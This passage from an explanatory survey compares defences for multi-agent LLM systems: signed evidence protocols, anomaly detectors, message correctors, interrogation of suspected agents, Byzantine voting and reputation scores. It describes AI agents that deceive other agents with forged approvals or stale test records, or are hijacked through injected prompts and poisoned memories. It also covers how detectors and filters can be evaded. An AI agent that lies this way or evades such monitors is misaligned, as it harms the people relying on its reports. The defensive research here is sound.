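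A separate group of 35 true messages used unusual spellings of addresses, file names or numbers. PCM accepted only 5, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18. An honest sender can usually fix such a message and send it again, but someone has to build the software to do this.

There are several reasons not to treat the result of 10 against 712 as a forecast. Ghosh works at Cygnux Labs, which builds Tracekit, the reference software for PCM. Ghosh also wrote the list of lies, and 265 of the 712 involve forged or misused evidence. Plain A2A has no place for evidence and no rule for checking it, so it was bound to accept all 265. A different list would change the share of lies that each system accepts.

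Ghosh modelled the rival protocols from their specifications rather than testing the software that companies run. Some modelling choices affected the results. The AP2 model rejected 63 false approvals only because the test messages lacked values that a real AP2 message would contain. Ghosh's best estimate is therefore that AP2 would accept 553 lies, not 504, which makes PCM's advantage larger.

In the first run of this test, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including six that used an approval of one call to support a different call. Ghosh then fixed three faults, added 47 messages and ran the test again. The fixes are real improvements, but the final score comes largely from messages that had already exposed the faults. A fresh set of lies from someone else would be a harder test.

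### Evidence that is out of date

All ten lies that PCM accepted cited real events. In five, the tests passed, somebody changed the code, the tests failed, and A sent the record of the earlier pass. In the other five, A wrote a file twice and cited the first version. Ghosh had planned for PCM to accept no lies, so by that standard it failed.

The benchmark contained exactly ten lies of this kind, so PCM caught none of them. The overall rate of 1.4% mostly reflects how few of them Ghosh included. They may be much more common in practice, because programmers and coding agents change code all the time, and a faulty agent could easily cite an old test run without meaning to deceive.

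The cause is what a PCM claim means. "The tests passed" means that they passed in at least one run, not that they would pass now. A chooses which records to send, and a record of a pass at 10:00 doesn't show that the tests failed at 10:30.

B can already reduce the risk in three ways. It can set an age limit on the oldest record attached, since A could always add a newer one that proves nothing. If B knows when the code last changed, it can reject any test result from before then. And if B has the file in question, it can hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the claim, which is the only one of the three checks that completely rules out a later change.

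Ghosh has also designed two changes for a later version. One would make A send every record from the test run up to the present. The signer would mark the latest record in A's session when it signs the message, and each record would contain the hash of the one before it, so A could not leave out the failure at 10:30. This change would add about 1 KB for each record after the test run, and it would not reveal a failure in another agent's session.

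The other change would tie the result to a particular version of the code. The executor would fetch that version into a fresh folder that A cannot edit, run the tests there, and record the version's identifier. B could then compare that identifier with the version it is about to use. A pass at 10:00 would remain valid, but only for the version tested. Ghosh tested neither change.

### Who keeps the record

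With PCM, B no longer has to trust A, but it has to trust the signer and the executor. Anyone who steals the signer's key can send messages as any of its agents, invent approvals and fabricate records, because the current version uses one key for all of these. An executor that recorded a web request under the name of a command-line tool could also make a false test claim look proven.

Who runs the signer therefore matters. Ghosh suggests running it under a different user account, on a different machine or in a separate organisation. If A's owner runs it, B is trusting A's owner. That may be fine if B is worried that A is faulty or hijacked, but it is little help against an owner who wants to deceive B, like some of the principals in the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues.

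Two other designs keep the record somewhere else. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which the agent's *runtime*, the software that carries out the language model's tool calls, keeps the record. When the model calls a tool to search a mailbox, the runtime does the search and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as the senders' names. It protects the receipt with an HMAC whose key is never exposed to the model.

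The model then writes its answer and labels each claim by its source, for example as a direct result, an inference or a report that nothing was found. These categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that studied the sources of knowledge. The runtime compares the claims with the receipts and flags a claim if, for example, the answer lists five emails from Alice but the receipt records three. If the answer includes the statement that Alice seems worried, the user sees it marked as an inference.

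Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It was weaker on inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and on invented sources (78.4%), which it checks by fetching the web page again. It wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free answers and added about 12 milliseconds.

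Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates above average only 87%. Each kind of error appears equally often, so the two figures should match. Basu also created the errors artificially, by changing a number or inserting a false source in an otherwise correct answer, and real mistakes may be subtler. For instance, a misleading paraphrase can agree with every count and name on the receipt.

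NabaOS suits a person who wants to know whether their own assistant is making things up, but it suits agent B less well. B would need the runtime's secret key to check a receipt, and with that key B could also forge receipts, which is the weakness that Donno and colleagues exploited. B would also have to trust whoever operates the runtime. Basu targets models that make mistakes, and the design assumes that the model does not deliberately mislabel its claims.

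In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects to any record that the agent's operator controls, since an operator with something to hide can alter it. Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the service that the agent called create the record instead. If A fetches order 81 from the shop's server, the server signs a receipt with its own key. Figuera compares this with a notary, who witnesses an act but doesn't work for the person who performed it.

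The server encrypts the receipt so that only A's owner can read it, then adds it to a public transparency log with witnesses. The server identifies the right encryption key from the signed token that A presents to get access, so A cannot substitute a different key. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them. A receipt is 467 bytes. The server takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the owner about 0.28 milliseconds to check it, not counting the time to reach the log.

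The three designs ask for trust in different parties:

| Design | Who records the event | Who can check the record | Whom the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM | A signer and executor outside the agent | Any receiver with the signer's public key | The signer and the executor |
| NabaOS | The agent's runtime | Whoever holds the runtime's secret key | The runtime and its operator |
| Notarized Agents | The service that the agent called | The agent's owner | The called service, and the log to return every receipt |

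Sello would help A's owner more than it would help B. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, so B cannot use them to decide on a refund unless the owner shares them. Sello also produces no receipt for events that involve no outside service, which would include the tests if they ran on A's own machine.

Figuera acknowledges further limits. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, so an empty log does not prove that the agent did nothing. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. A log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds. Each of the ten would pass its inclusion proof, and the owner would have no sign that the others existed. Downloading the whole log, or having services publish to several logs, would make such omissions harder.

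The largest obstacle to Sello is that every service has to issue receipts, and Figuera puts the number doing so in 2026 at zero. Figuera suggests that regulators might require receipts, payment systems might refuse to settle without them, or customers might pay more for services that provide them. PCM needs no cooperation from the shop's server, because the signer and executor record the call on A's side.

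## Screening messages for signs of falsehood

A team of agents can screen its own messages and remove or correct whatever looks false. Unlike attested records, screening does not need an outside witness. It works on ordinary sentences, whereas PCM can prove only claims written in a form it supports. It can catch honest mistakes as well as lies, because a false statement may look odd whatever its cause. Developers can add screening to an existing system without retraining the agents' models or persuading other companies to cooperate.

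Screening depends on false messages differing from true ones in some way that a program can detect. Supporters expect most false messages to be detectable because such messages contradict what other agents write or facts encoded in a model.

### Looking for the odd one out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat a team as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each channel between two agents. Their system works as follows:

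1. After each round of discussion, a small language model turns every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together.
2. A neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that write to it.
3. The network estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing arrows of the agents it flags, so their messages no longer reach anyone.

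G-Safeguard's network learns from labelled examples of attacks. Wang and colleagues tested it against agents told to argue for wrong answers to exam questions, against malicious tool outputs and against false entries in an agent's memory. In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain answered common-sense questions. Without a defence, the share of agents that were wrong or malicious rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds. With G-Safeguard it ended at 27.5%, so the errors stopped spreading but most of the original ones remained. A network trained on teams of eight also worked on a team of 65, where it cut the final share from 51% to 12%. In tests with malicious tool outputs, G-Safeguard sometimes made the results worse. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved more often with it than without it in all four team layouts.

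Labelled attacks are hard to collect, and a detector trained on one kind may miss another. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the detector G-Safeguard on injected prompts and tested it on poisoned memories. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random compromised agent as more suspicious than a random honest one, was only 60–64%, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 94–96% in their main test, where it was trained on labelled attack data.

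BlindGuard itself learns only from honest traffic. It represents each agent by three embeddings: the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages and the average of the whole team's. During training, the program adds random noise to some honest embeddings to imitate attacked agents, and a network learns to place honest agents close together and the noisy ones far away. In use, the suspicion score of agent *i* in a team of *N* is

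```
score(i) = −(1/N) × [sim(i,1) + sim(i,2) + ... + sim(i,N)]
```

where sim is the similarity of two agents' representations, at most 1. The less an agent resembles the rest of the team, the higher its score. BlindGuard then cuts off the three agents with the highest scores.

Miao and colleagues' detector scored 73–79% on poisoned memories, in a test where G-Safeguard scored 60–64%. Its AUROC across all attacks ranged from 60% to 94%. It did best on some of the tool attacks and worst on wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, probably because a wrong calculation reads much like a right one. Miao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They gave the compromised agents the right answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while defending the wrong answer. AUROC stayed at 76–84%, which is encouraging, though false messages that closely resemble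 honest ones would be a harder test.

This kind of screening adds little time. Three rounds of discussion took 0.56 minutes with BlindGuard and 0.53 without, and the detector makes no calls to a large language model. But it cut off exactly three agents because exactly three were compromised, and a real operator would not know the number. When a fixed threshold was used instead, BlindGuard did about as well in some layouts and worse in others. In a star-shaped team with poisoned memories, attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time with the threshold, up from 9.3%.

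*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) makes the strongest attempt to cover honest mistakes as well as attacks. It compresses the embeddings and the pattern of messages from all rounds so far, then tries to reconstruct the latest round. An agent that it reconstructs badly is unusual, so it removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error before the next round. In one mathematics problem, it first removed a malicious agent and then one that had made an honest mistake, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer.

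GUARDIAN can also save money, because the agents it removes make no more model calls. In a test where GPT-4o answered exam questions and one of four agents was compromised, ordinary debate took 8 calls and reached 70.2% accuracy, while GUARDIAN took 4.17 calls and reached 81.5%. However, DyLAN, which selects the most useful agents and stops once they agree, took 4.19 calls and reached 80.1% without looking for attackers. Much of GUARDIAN's gain over ordinary debate may therefore come from having fewer agents and shorter discussions.

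GUARDIAN also removes some agents that did nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues scored each removal 1 if the agent was at fault and 0 if not, giving early rounds more weight. For honest errors, the average was between 67% and 92%, depending on the dataset, so by that weighted count up to a third of removals hit the wrong agent. Removing the wrong agent does little harm when four agents are answering the same question, but it could ruin a task in which only one agent has the necessary document, as in many of the scenarios that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran.

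### The false approval in an embedding detector

Suppose A writes "Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order" when Alice approved nothing. The detector turns the sentence into an embedding, which depends only on the words, so the embedding would be the same if the sentence were true. If the other messages are also the same, A gets the same score either way.

If A and B are the only agents, BlindGuard's formula can't single out either one. It gives both the same score, −(1 + sim(A,B))/2, because each agent's similarity to itself is 1 and similarity is symmetric.

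A larger team can make things worse. Suppose A is one of five customer-service agents whose refund requests a detector compares, and any two routine requests have a similarity of 0.9 (the numbers are invented). If A sends the false approval in the usual words, its score is −(1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = −0.92, the same as everyone else's. If A instead reports truthfully that Alice has not answered and the tests crashed, its message has a similarity of only 0.7 to the others. A's score then rises to −0.76 while the others' rise only to −0.88, so the detector would flag A's truthful message.

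An unusual message was better evidence of error in the published tests than it is when agents divide up a job and write about different tasks. The agents in those tests were mostly answering the same question, and most of them were honest. Wang and colleagues did test agents with different roles, and G-Safeguard identified over 80% of attackers correctly, but those agents were still answering shared exam questions.

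### Correcting messages on the way

ARGUS, a system from Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, looks for conflict with known facts. It places a "corrective agent", which is a language model with special instructions, on selected channels:

1. Before the first round, ARGUS chooses channels that lie on many of the shortest routes between agents, while trying to cover as many senders as it can.
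2. The corrective agent reads each message sentence by sentence and picks out factual claims, contradictions and vague wording.
3. It compares these with what the model learned in training.
4. If it finds a conflict, it rewrites the message with a correction and an explanation meant to persuade the receiver.
5. It also guesses what the false messages are trying to achieve. In the next round, ARGUS favours busy, central channels whose messages resemble that suspected goal.

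To test this, Li and colleagues built MisinfoTask, a dataset of 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments and the corresponding truths. They introduced the false arguments through one agent's instructions, one agent's tool or a document store that all the agents shared. A GPT-4o judge then decided whether the task had succeeded and scored the final answer from 0 to 10 for "misinformation toxicity", or how closely it matched what the attacker wanted. Without an attack, toxicity averaged 1.28 and 87% of tasks succeeded. The attacks raised average toxicity to 4.71 and cut success to 68%.

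The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract, Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) report that ARGUS reduced toxicity by about 28.17% and improved task success by about 10.33%, the same figures as in the 2025 version. The detailed results in that first version support both figures if they are relative changes. Toxicity fell by 28.18% for false instructions, 20.38% for the document store and 35.95% for tools, which averages 28.17%. The introduction gives 38.24%, which the results do not support. Averaged over four models, task success under attack rose from 70.8% to 78.0%, a gain of about 7 percentage points, which is less than half of the drop the attacks had caused.

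Li and colleagues also gave the corrective agent the truth about each false argument, but this helped surprisingly little. With false instructions, toxicity fell from 3.50 to 3.32. When the agent could not move between channels, toxicity rose to 4.55. This suggests that on MisinfoTask the agent already had most of the information it needed, and that its position mattered more. That result is likely with this dataset because the researchers define misinformation as content that contradicts what a model learned in training. They acknowledge that information that comes from outside sources and changes over time would need other defences.

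The refund message is information of that kind. Suppose the corrective agent sits between A and B. It separates the claim about Alice from the claims about the tests and the order. Its model learned nothing in training about Alice's decisions, and the approval is consistent with the request, since $120 is below $200, so the agent finds no conflict and passes the message on. If A had added "the tests passed, so the code cannot contain a bug", the agent could have corrected that claim, because any good model would have learned in training that tests can miss bugs.

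Guessing the attacker's goal doesn't help much either, because the obvious guess is a refund, and everyone who makes an honest refund request wants that too. The corrective agent could mark all approvals as unconfirmed, which might make B more careful, but true approvals would also be marked.

Rewriting a message also invalidates A's signature, even if the corrective agent changes only one word. B would have to check the signature before correcting the message, or else trust a corrector that signs its own version.

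### Checking single sentences

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, which checks every agent's message after each round. One model call labels each sentence true or false, gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, and writes a correction for each sentence labeled false. STAR adds up the scores of an agent's sentences labeled false. If the total passes a threshold, the other agents see the message with the corrections added, and the suspected agent loses its vote on the final answer. Its true sentences still reach the team, which is an advantage over cutting the agent off.

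The tests used five agents, two of them malicious, and 400 questions from each of three sets covering general knowledge, common sense and logic. The malicious agents acted independently in half of the tests. In the other half, they read each other's messages and either backed a persuasive lie or invented a new one. With no defence in place, working together cut the share of correct answers from 35.7% to 30.3%.

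Luo and colleagues also ran several rival defences in the same tests. The accuracy figures below are averages over both kinds of attack, the three question sets and three models:

| Defence | Correct answers | Text processed by language models, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.0 |
| Extra reviewers that challenge and inspect messages | 45% | 1.4 |
| ARGUS | 48% | 7.7 |
| BlindGuard | 52% | not measured |
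| G-Safeguard | 58% | not measured |
| STAR | 70% | 2.0 |

STAR's gain of 37 percentage points is much larger than ARGUS's 7 on MisinfoTask, but the tests are very different. In STAR's test, two agents in five were malicious, and the questions had fixed answers that the checking model might know. The gain also depended on the model behind the agents. Against independent attackers on general-knowledge questions, STAR added 45 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 12 for the stronger Qwen-Plus, which was harder to mislead in the first place. Today's best models are stronger still, so they may gain less on questions like these.

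The ranking of the rival methods also depends on the test. G-Safeguard beat ARGUS here by ten points. In Li and colleagues' tests on MisinfoTask, G-Safeguard lowered toxicity but barely changed the success rate under attack, which was 70.7% with it and 70.8% without it. MisinfoTask has open-ended tasks that agents divide between them, so disconnecting an agent probably loses useful work. In both papers, the researchers' own method performed best overall.

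STAR flagged more than 70% of malicious agents in every setting. A program that flagged every agent would score 100% on this measure, because it doesn't count how many honest agents lost their votes.

A true sentence can also mislead. One question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", but the attacker was arguing for "building". STAR accepted two sentences about the building's need for power, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and objected only to the conclusion, with a confidence of 0.40. STAR would have the same problem as ARGUS in the refund case, because its checking model has no record of what Alice did.

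### Questioning suspected agents

AgentXposed, which Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who's the Mole?*, examines the sender's behaviour. A language model uses each agent's role and early messages to score it from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility. The language model updates the scores as the discussion continues. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, AgentXposed questions it using the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. Each question depends on the previous answers, and another model call scores the replies.

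Xie and colleagues tested AgentXposed on agents that hid their intentions. Some pushed for worse solutions, shifted the team to a different problem or wasted time with unnecessary detail. Others presented invented facts as common knowledge, which is closest to the false approval. When the agents discussed exam questions as equals, 78% of the agents that AgentXposed flagged for invented facts were malicious, and it caught 68% of the malicious ones. It caught only 56% of the time-wasters. Cruder attacks were much easier to detect, and AgentXposed caught up to 95% of them in teams run by a coordinator.

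Questioning can reveal information missing from the first message. If B asks where the approval came from, a hijacked agent may contradict itself or name the web page that contained the injected text. But a faulty agent that misread Alice's reply isn't trying to deceive B, so it may repeat its mistake consistently, and no change in its personality scores would reveal the error. The method also requires extra model calls to write the questions, answer them and score the replies.

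Xie and colleagues compared removing a flagged agent with reminding it of its role and task. Removal improved accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic. On programming tasks, removal lowered accuracy in every type of team, while reminders raised it by 2 to 4 points. The researchers suggest that programming benefits from having more agents, even if one has caused problems.

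### How many honest messages a screen would stop

False messages were far more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in an ordinary business. Two in five agents were malicious in the STAR tests, and one in four in the attacks on GUARDIAN. Suppose instead that one message in 100 is false, and that a detector flags 80% of false messages and 10% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 80 false ones and 990 honest ones, or about twelve honest messages for every false one.

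Raising the threshold would flag fewer honest messages but let more false ones through. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged message. If B only asks for a second source, 990 false alarms cause some delay. If the system cuts the sender off, as G-Safeguard and BlindGuard do, the same false alarms could stop the business from working.

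## Comparing the answers of several agents

B can also avoid relying on any single agent by paying only when most of several agents confirm a claim. The honest agents can then outvote a few liars without anyone having to identify them. An honest agent that gives an unusual answer may be outvoted, but it stays in the team.

The idea of comparing answers is much older than language models. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wrote that, apart from using more dependable circuits, the only way they knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. The vote works only if the working processors start from the same input, but a faulty part can give them different values.

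### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport and colleagues described this difficulty as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to the lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may say anything to anyone. Hence the term *Byzantine agent*, for one that may behave in any way at all, including telling different receivers different things. A solution must satisfy two conditions:

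1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

If one of three generals is a traitor, unsigned messages cannot guarantee both that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack to meet the second condition.

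Now suppose the commander is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before and so attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander and retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have done different things, which breaks the first condition.

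The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. If a method let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors, three generals could use it by each playing *f* of the parts. One traitor among the three would control only *f* parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors, which means four members for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three.

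Four generals can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still hold two correct values each. If the commander sent three different orders, all three lieutenants hold the same three values and all default to retreat. This takes nine messages. Tolerating two traitors among seven generals takes another round of relaying and 156 messages.

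Signatures solve the three-general problem. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders. Both then know that the commander is a traitor and apply the same default. A traitorous lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because it cannot forge a loyal commander's signature. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signed messages the two conditions can hold for any number of traitors, provided messages between loyal generals arrive and a missing message can be detected.

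In the refund case, signatures would expose an agent A that told B "Alice approved" and told the shop's auditing agent "Alice refused". But if the agents then vote on what each observed, the honest ones still need a majority, because signatures ensure that everyone counts the same votes but don't prevent false ones.

The bound also requires the designer to know how many agents could turn malicious. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical model fixes this number in advance, whereas a compromise can spread from one language-model agent to another. A group of seven agents can tolerate two malicious members, but the guarantee no longer holds if the second passes an injected instruction on to a third and compromises it too.

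### When everyone receives the same lie

The two conditions guarantee agreement, but they guarantee agreement on the sender's own value only if the sender is honest, and they do not guarantee that anybody learns the truth. Suppose A tells B and three other agents that Alice approved the refund, when she did not. The four compare messages, find that they all received the same one, and agree that Alice approved. The procedure has worked as designed, but comparing messages cannot expose a lie that A tells every receiver in the same way.

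Lamport and colleagues acknowledged that "a faulty input device may provide meaningless input values" and that their solution ensures only that all the processors use the same value. For important inputs, they recommended several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system.

Extra agents help if they make extra observations. Suppose each of three agents independently checks the price of order 81 and is wrong 10% of the time. If there is only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote is wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three instead ask A for the price and A is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is also wrong 10% of the time. Staab and Muller (2010), in *MITRA*, a general model of how agents decide whom to trust, warn about such "correlated evidence", where the receiver counts one observation several times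 because it arrives by several routes. Agents that run on the same model may also share its errors, even when each does its own check.

B can ask several agents to check the price, because any agent with access to the shop's database can look it up. Alice's approval is harder to check. If only A talked to Alice, adding ten more agents to the vote adds no information about what she said.

### Trimming extreme values

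Numbers allow something more flexible than a vote. In *trimmed averaging*, the receiver sorts the reports, drops the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, and averages the rest. Suppose four agents estimate how many days a delivery will take, and one of them may be lying:

| Reports | Ordinary average | After dropping the lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 100 | 33.25 | 11.5 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
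| 10, 11, 11.9, 12 | 11.225 | 11.45 |

The false report is 100 in the first row, 13 in the second and 11.9 in the third. Trimming removes the 100, which would have tripled the average. It also removes the 13, but it drops an honest 10 too, which leaves the result half a day above the honest average of 11. Trimming keeps the false 11.9 because it lies between two honest reports.

If at most *f* agents lie, no surviving value can be higher than every honest report. Such a value would have to come from a liar, and so would the *f* values dropped from the top, since they are at least as high. That would make *f* + 1 liars. The same argument applies to the lowest values. A liar can therefore move the result only within the range of the honest reports, here 10 to 12.

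Whether a shift of half a day matters depends on the use. If the shop pays compensation for any delivery that will take more than 11 days, the false 13 is enough to trigger a payment. The method also gives little protection if the honest reports are far apart. For a yes-or-no claim such as "Alice approved", trimming is equivalent to a majority vote.

### Can language models reach agreement?

The classical results assume that every honest participant follows the procedure exactly, but a language model given the procedure as a prompt may not. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with a deliberately easy task in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any outcome. In every round, all the agents sent each other a number and a short justification,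 then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones ended with the same number and at least one honest agent had started with it.

Of 600 runs with no malicious agents, 41.6% succeeded. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Groups of 4 agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Merely telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

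Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid value. For a refund, running out of time would be the safer failure, since B would not pay.

But the malicious agents had instructions to prevent agreement, not to steer the group to a particular false value. They also had to send the same message to everyone, so the experiment left out the conflicting messages that make the generals' problem hard. The models were small, and larger ones may well do better, as the larger of the two that Berdoz and colleagues tested did.

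Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used a similar game to test whether classical methods could repair the failures. Fifteen honest agents, running on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, tried to agree on a number while a varying number of malicious agents pushed some of them toward high numbers and others toward low ones. The 3*f* + 1 bound allows up to seven malicious agents in this setup, but the groups often failed with far fewer.

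The repair was the first step of trimmed averaging. Before a model received the other agents' numbers, ordinary software removed the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, with *f* equal to the number of malicious agents. The model then chose its next number from what remained. This table gives the share of runs that reached agreement, at three settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is:

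| Temperature | 2 malicious, no filter | 2 malicious, filter | 4 malicious, no filter | 4 malicious, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the differences between temperatures mean little, but the effect of the filter is too large to be due to chance. No unfiltered group with six malicious agents reached agreement, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

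These failures are consistent with the theory. The bound shows that a successful procedure exists, but a prompted model was not following it. The filter worked because it did part of the task for the model.

Anand and Pappas also set the filter to remove six values from each end when there were no malicious agents, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from showing each model only a few numbers from the middle of the range, which leaves it less to choose between even when no agent is malicious. The test also shows that, at least in this game, a designer needs to know only an upper limit on the number of malicious agents.

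The malicious agents did not know about the filter, and their instructions led them to propose values near the ends of the range, where the filter removes values automatically. Anand and Pappas say that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. Such values would resemble the false 11.9 in the delivery example, and this kind of adversary matters most for plausible false messages. On a second network, where some agents could not reach others, the filter added little because the honest agents usually agreed without it.

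### Who decides how confident to be

Agents can also try to judge whether an answer is right, which could let a minority prevail. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that teams of seven agents kept their agreement on school arithmetic problems with as many as six malicious members. The classical bound for seven agents is two malicious members, but it applies only when agents have no information except each other's messages, and an agent that can do the arithmetic itself has another source.

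Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. That is an obvious target, because a malicious agent can report whatever confidence it likes. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, note that the original test used ten hand-picked problems, and propose that receivers compute the confidence instead. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent does the following:

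1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores each one with its own model, ignoring any confidence the sender reports.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It writes a new answer using the ones that remain, and repeats the process.

Dropping messages can split a network into groups that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be well connected, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more links to agents outside that group.

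They compared the two methods in teams of seven over six rounds. Malicious agents gave a weak model's answers and reported a confidence of 1.0. The first three tests had one malicious agent, two weak honest agents and four strong ones. The last had three malicious agents and four running on GPT-5.6-Sol. In the results below, every agent could reach every other:

| Test | Strong agents' accuracy before discussion, in the SAC runs | Majority of honest agents right, CP-WBFT | Majority of honest agents right, SAC |
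|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, harder school problems | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| Common-sense questions | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | 100% | 10% | 93% |

A single agent with a false confidence score was enough to ruin the results of teams that used CP-WBFT. SAC prevented this, but mostly by preserving answers the strong agents already had right. On HMMT-25, the GPT-5.6-Sol agents would have done better without communicating. SAC helped weaker agents in some tests. In one with small Qwen models, the weak agents' accuracy on mathematics rose from 42% to 55%. A team of seven using SAC for six rounds makes 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

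Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of malicious behaviour, and they acknowledge that SAC depends on how well each agent can score an answer. An agent that is wrong but overconfident may reject its neighbours' correct answers. A good model can check a mathematics answer by working through the steps, but it cannot use that method to check whether Alice gave her approval. ARGUS and STAR could not check this either.

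### Weighting agents by their track record

If B cannot judge a claim, it may still have a record of how often the sender has been right. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes an earlier system, Trusted MultiLLMN, in which agents with better reputations have more voting power. Developers are also building shared records of reputation. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where users can post feedback about agents.

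A simple way to turn a record into a number comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If an agent has *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, its score is

```
score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)
```

An agent's score is (g + 1) / (g + b + 2), where g and b are the numbers of good and bad outcomes so far. This is the expected chance of a good outcome next time, if every possible rate of honesty was equally likely at the start. A new agent scores 1/2. After seven good outcomes and one bad one, it scores 8/10. The formula suits a faulty agent whose error rate stays about the same, because its record then becomes a better guide to the next message as it grows.

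A malicious agent can choose when to lie. Suppose B accepts any claim from an agent that scores at least 0.95. A makes 98 truthful refund requests of $20 each, and its score reaches 99/100. It then falsely claims that Alice approved a refund of $5,000, and B pays. Even if the shop discovers the lie at once, A's score falls only to 99/101, or 0.98. B would pay five such claims, $25,000 in all, before the score fell below the limit, to 99/105.

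Fraudsters tried this on eBay long before language-model agents existed. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who attempted to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers over 1,000 days to measure how profitable such strategies are under each of five reputation systems. Under the beta system, sellers who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones earned 26% more than honest sellers, even though buyers always reported truthfully. Sellers who cheated at random earned 37% less than honest ones, so a test with only random cheats would have made the system look effective.

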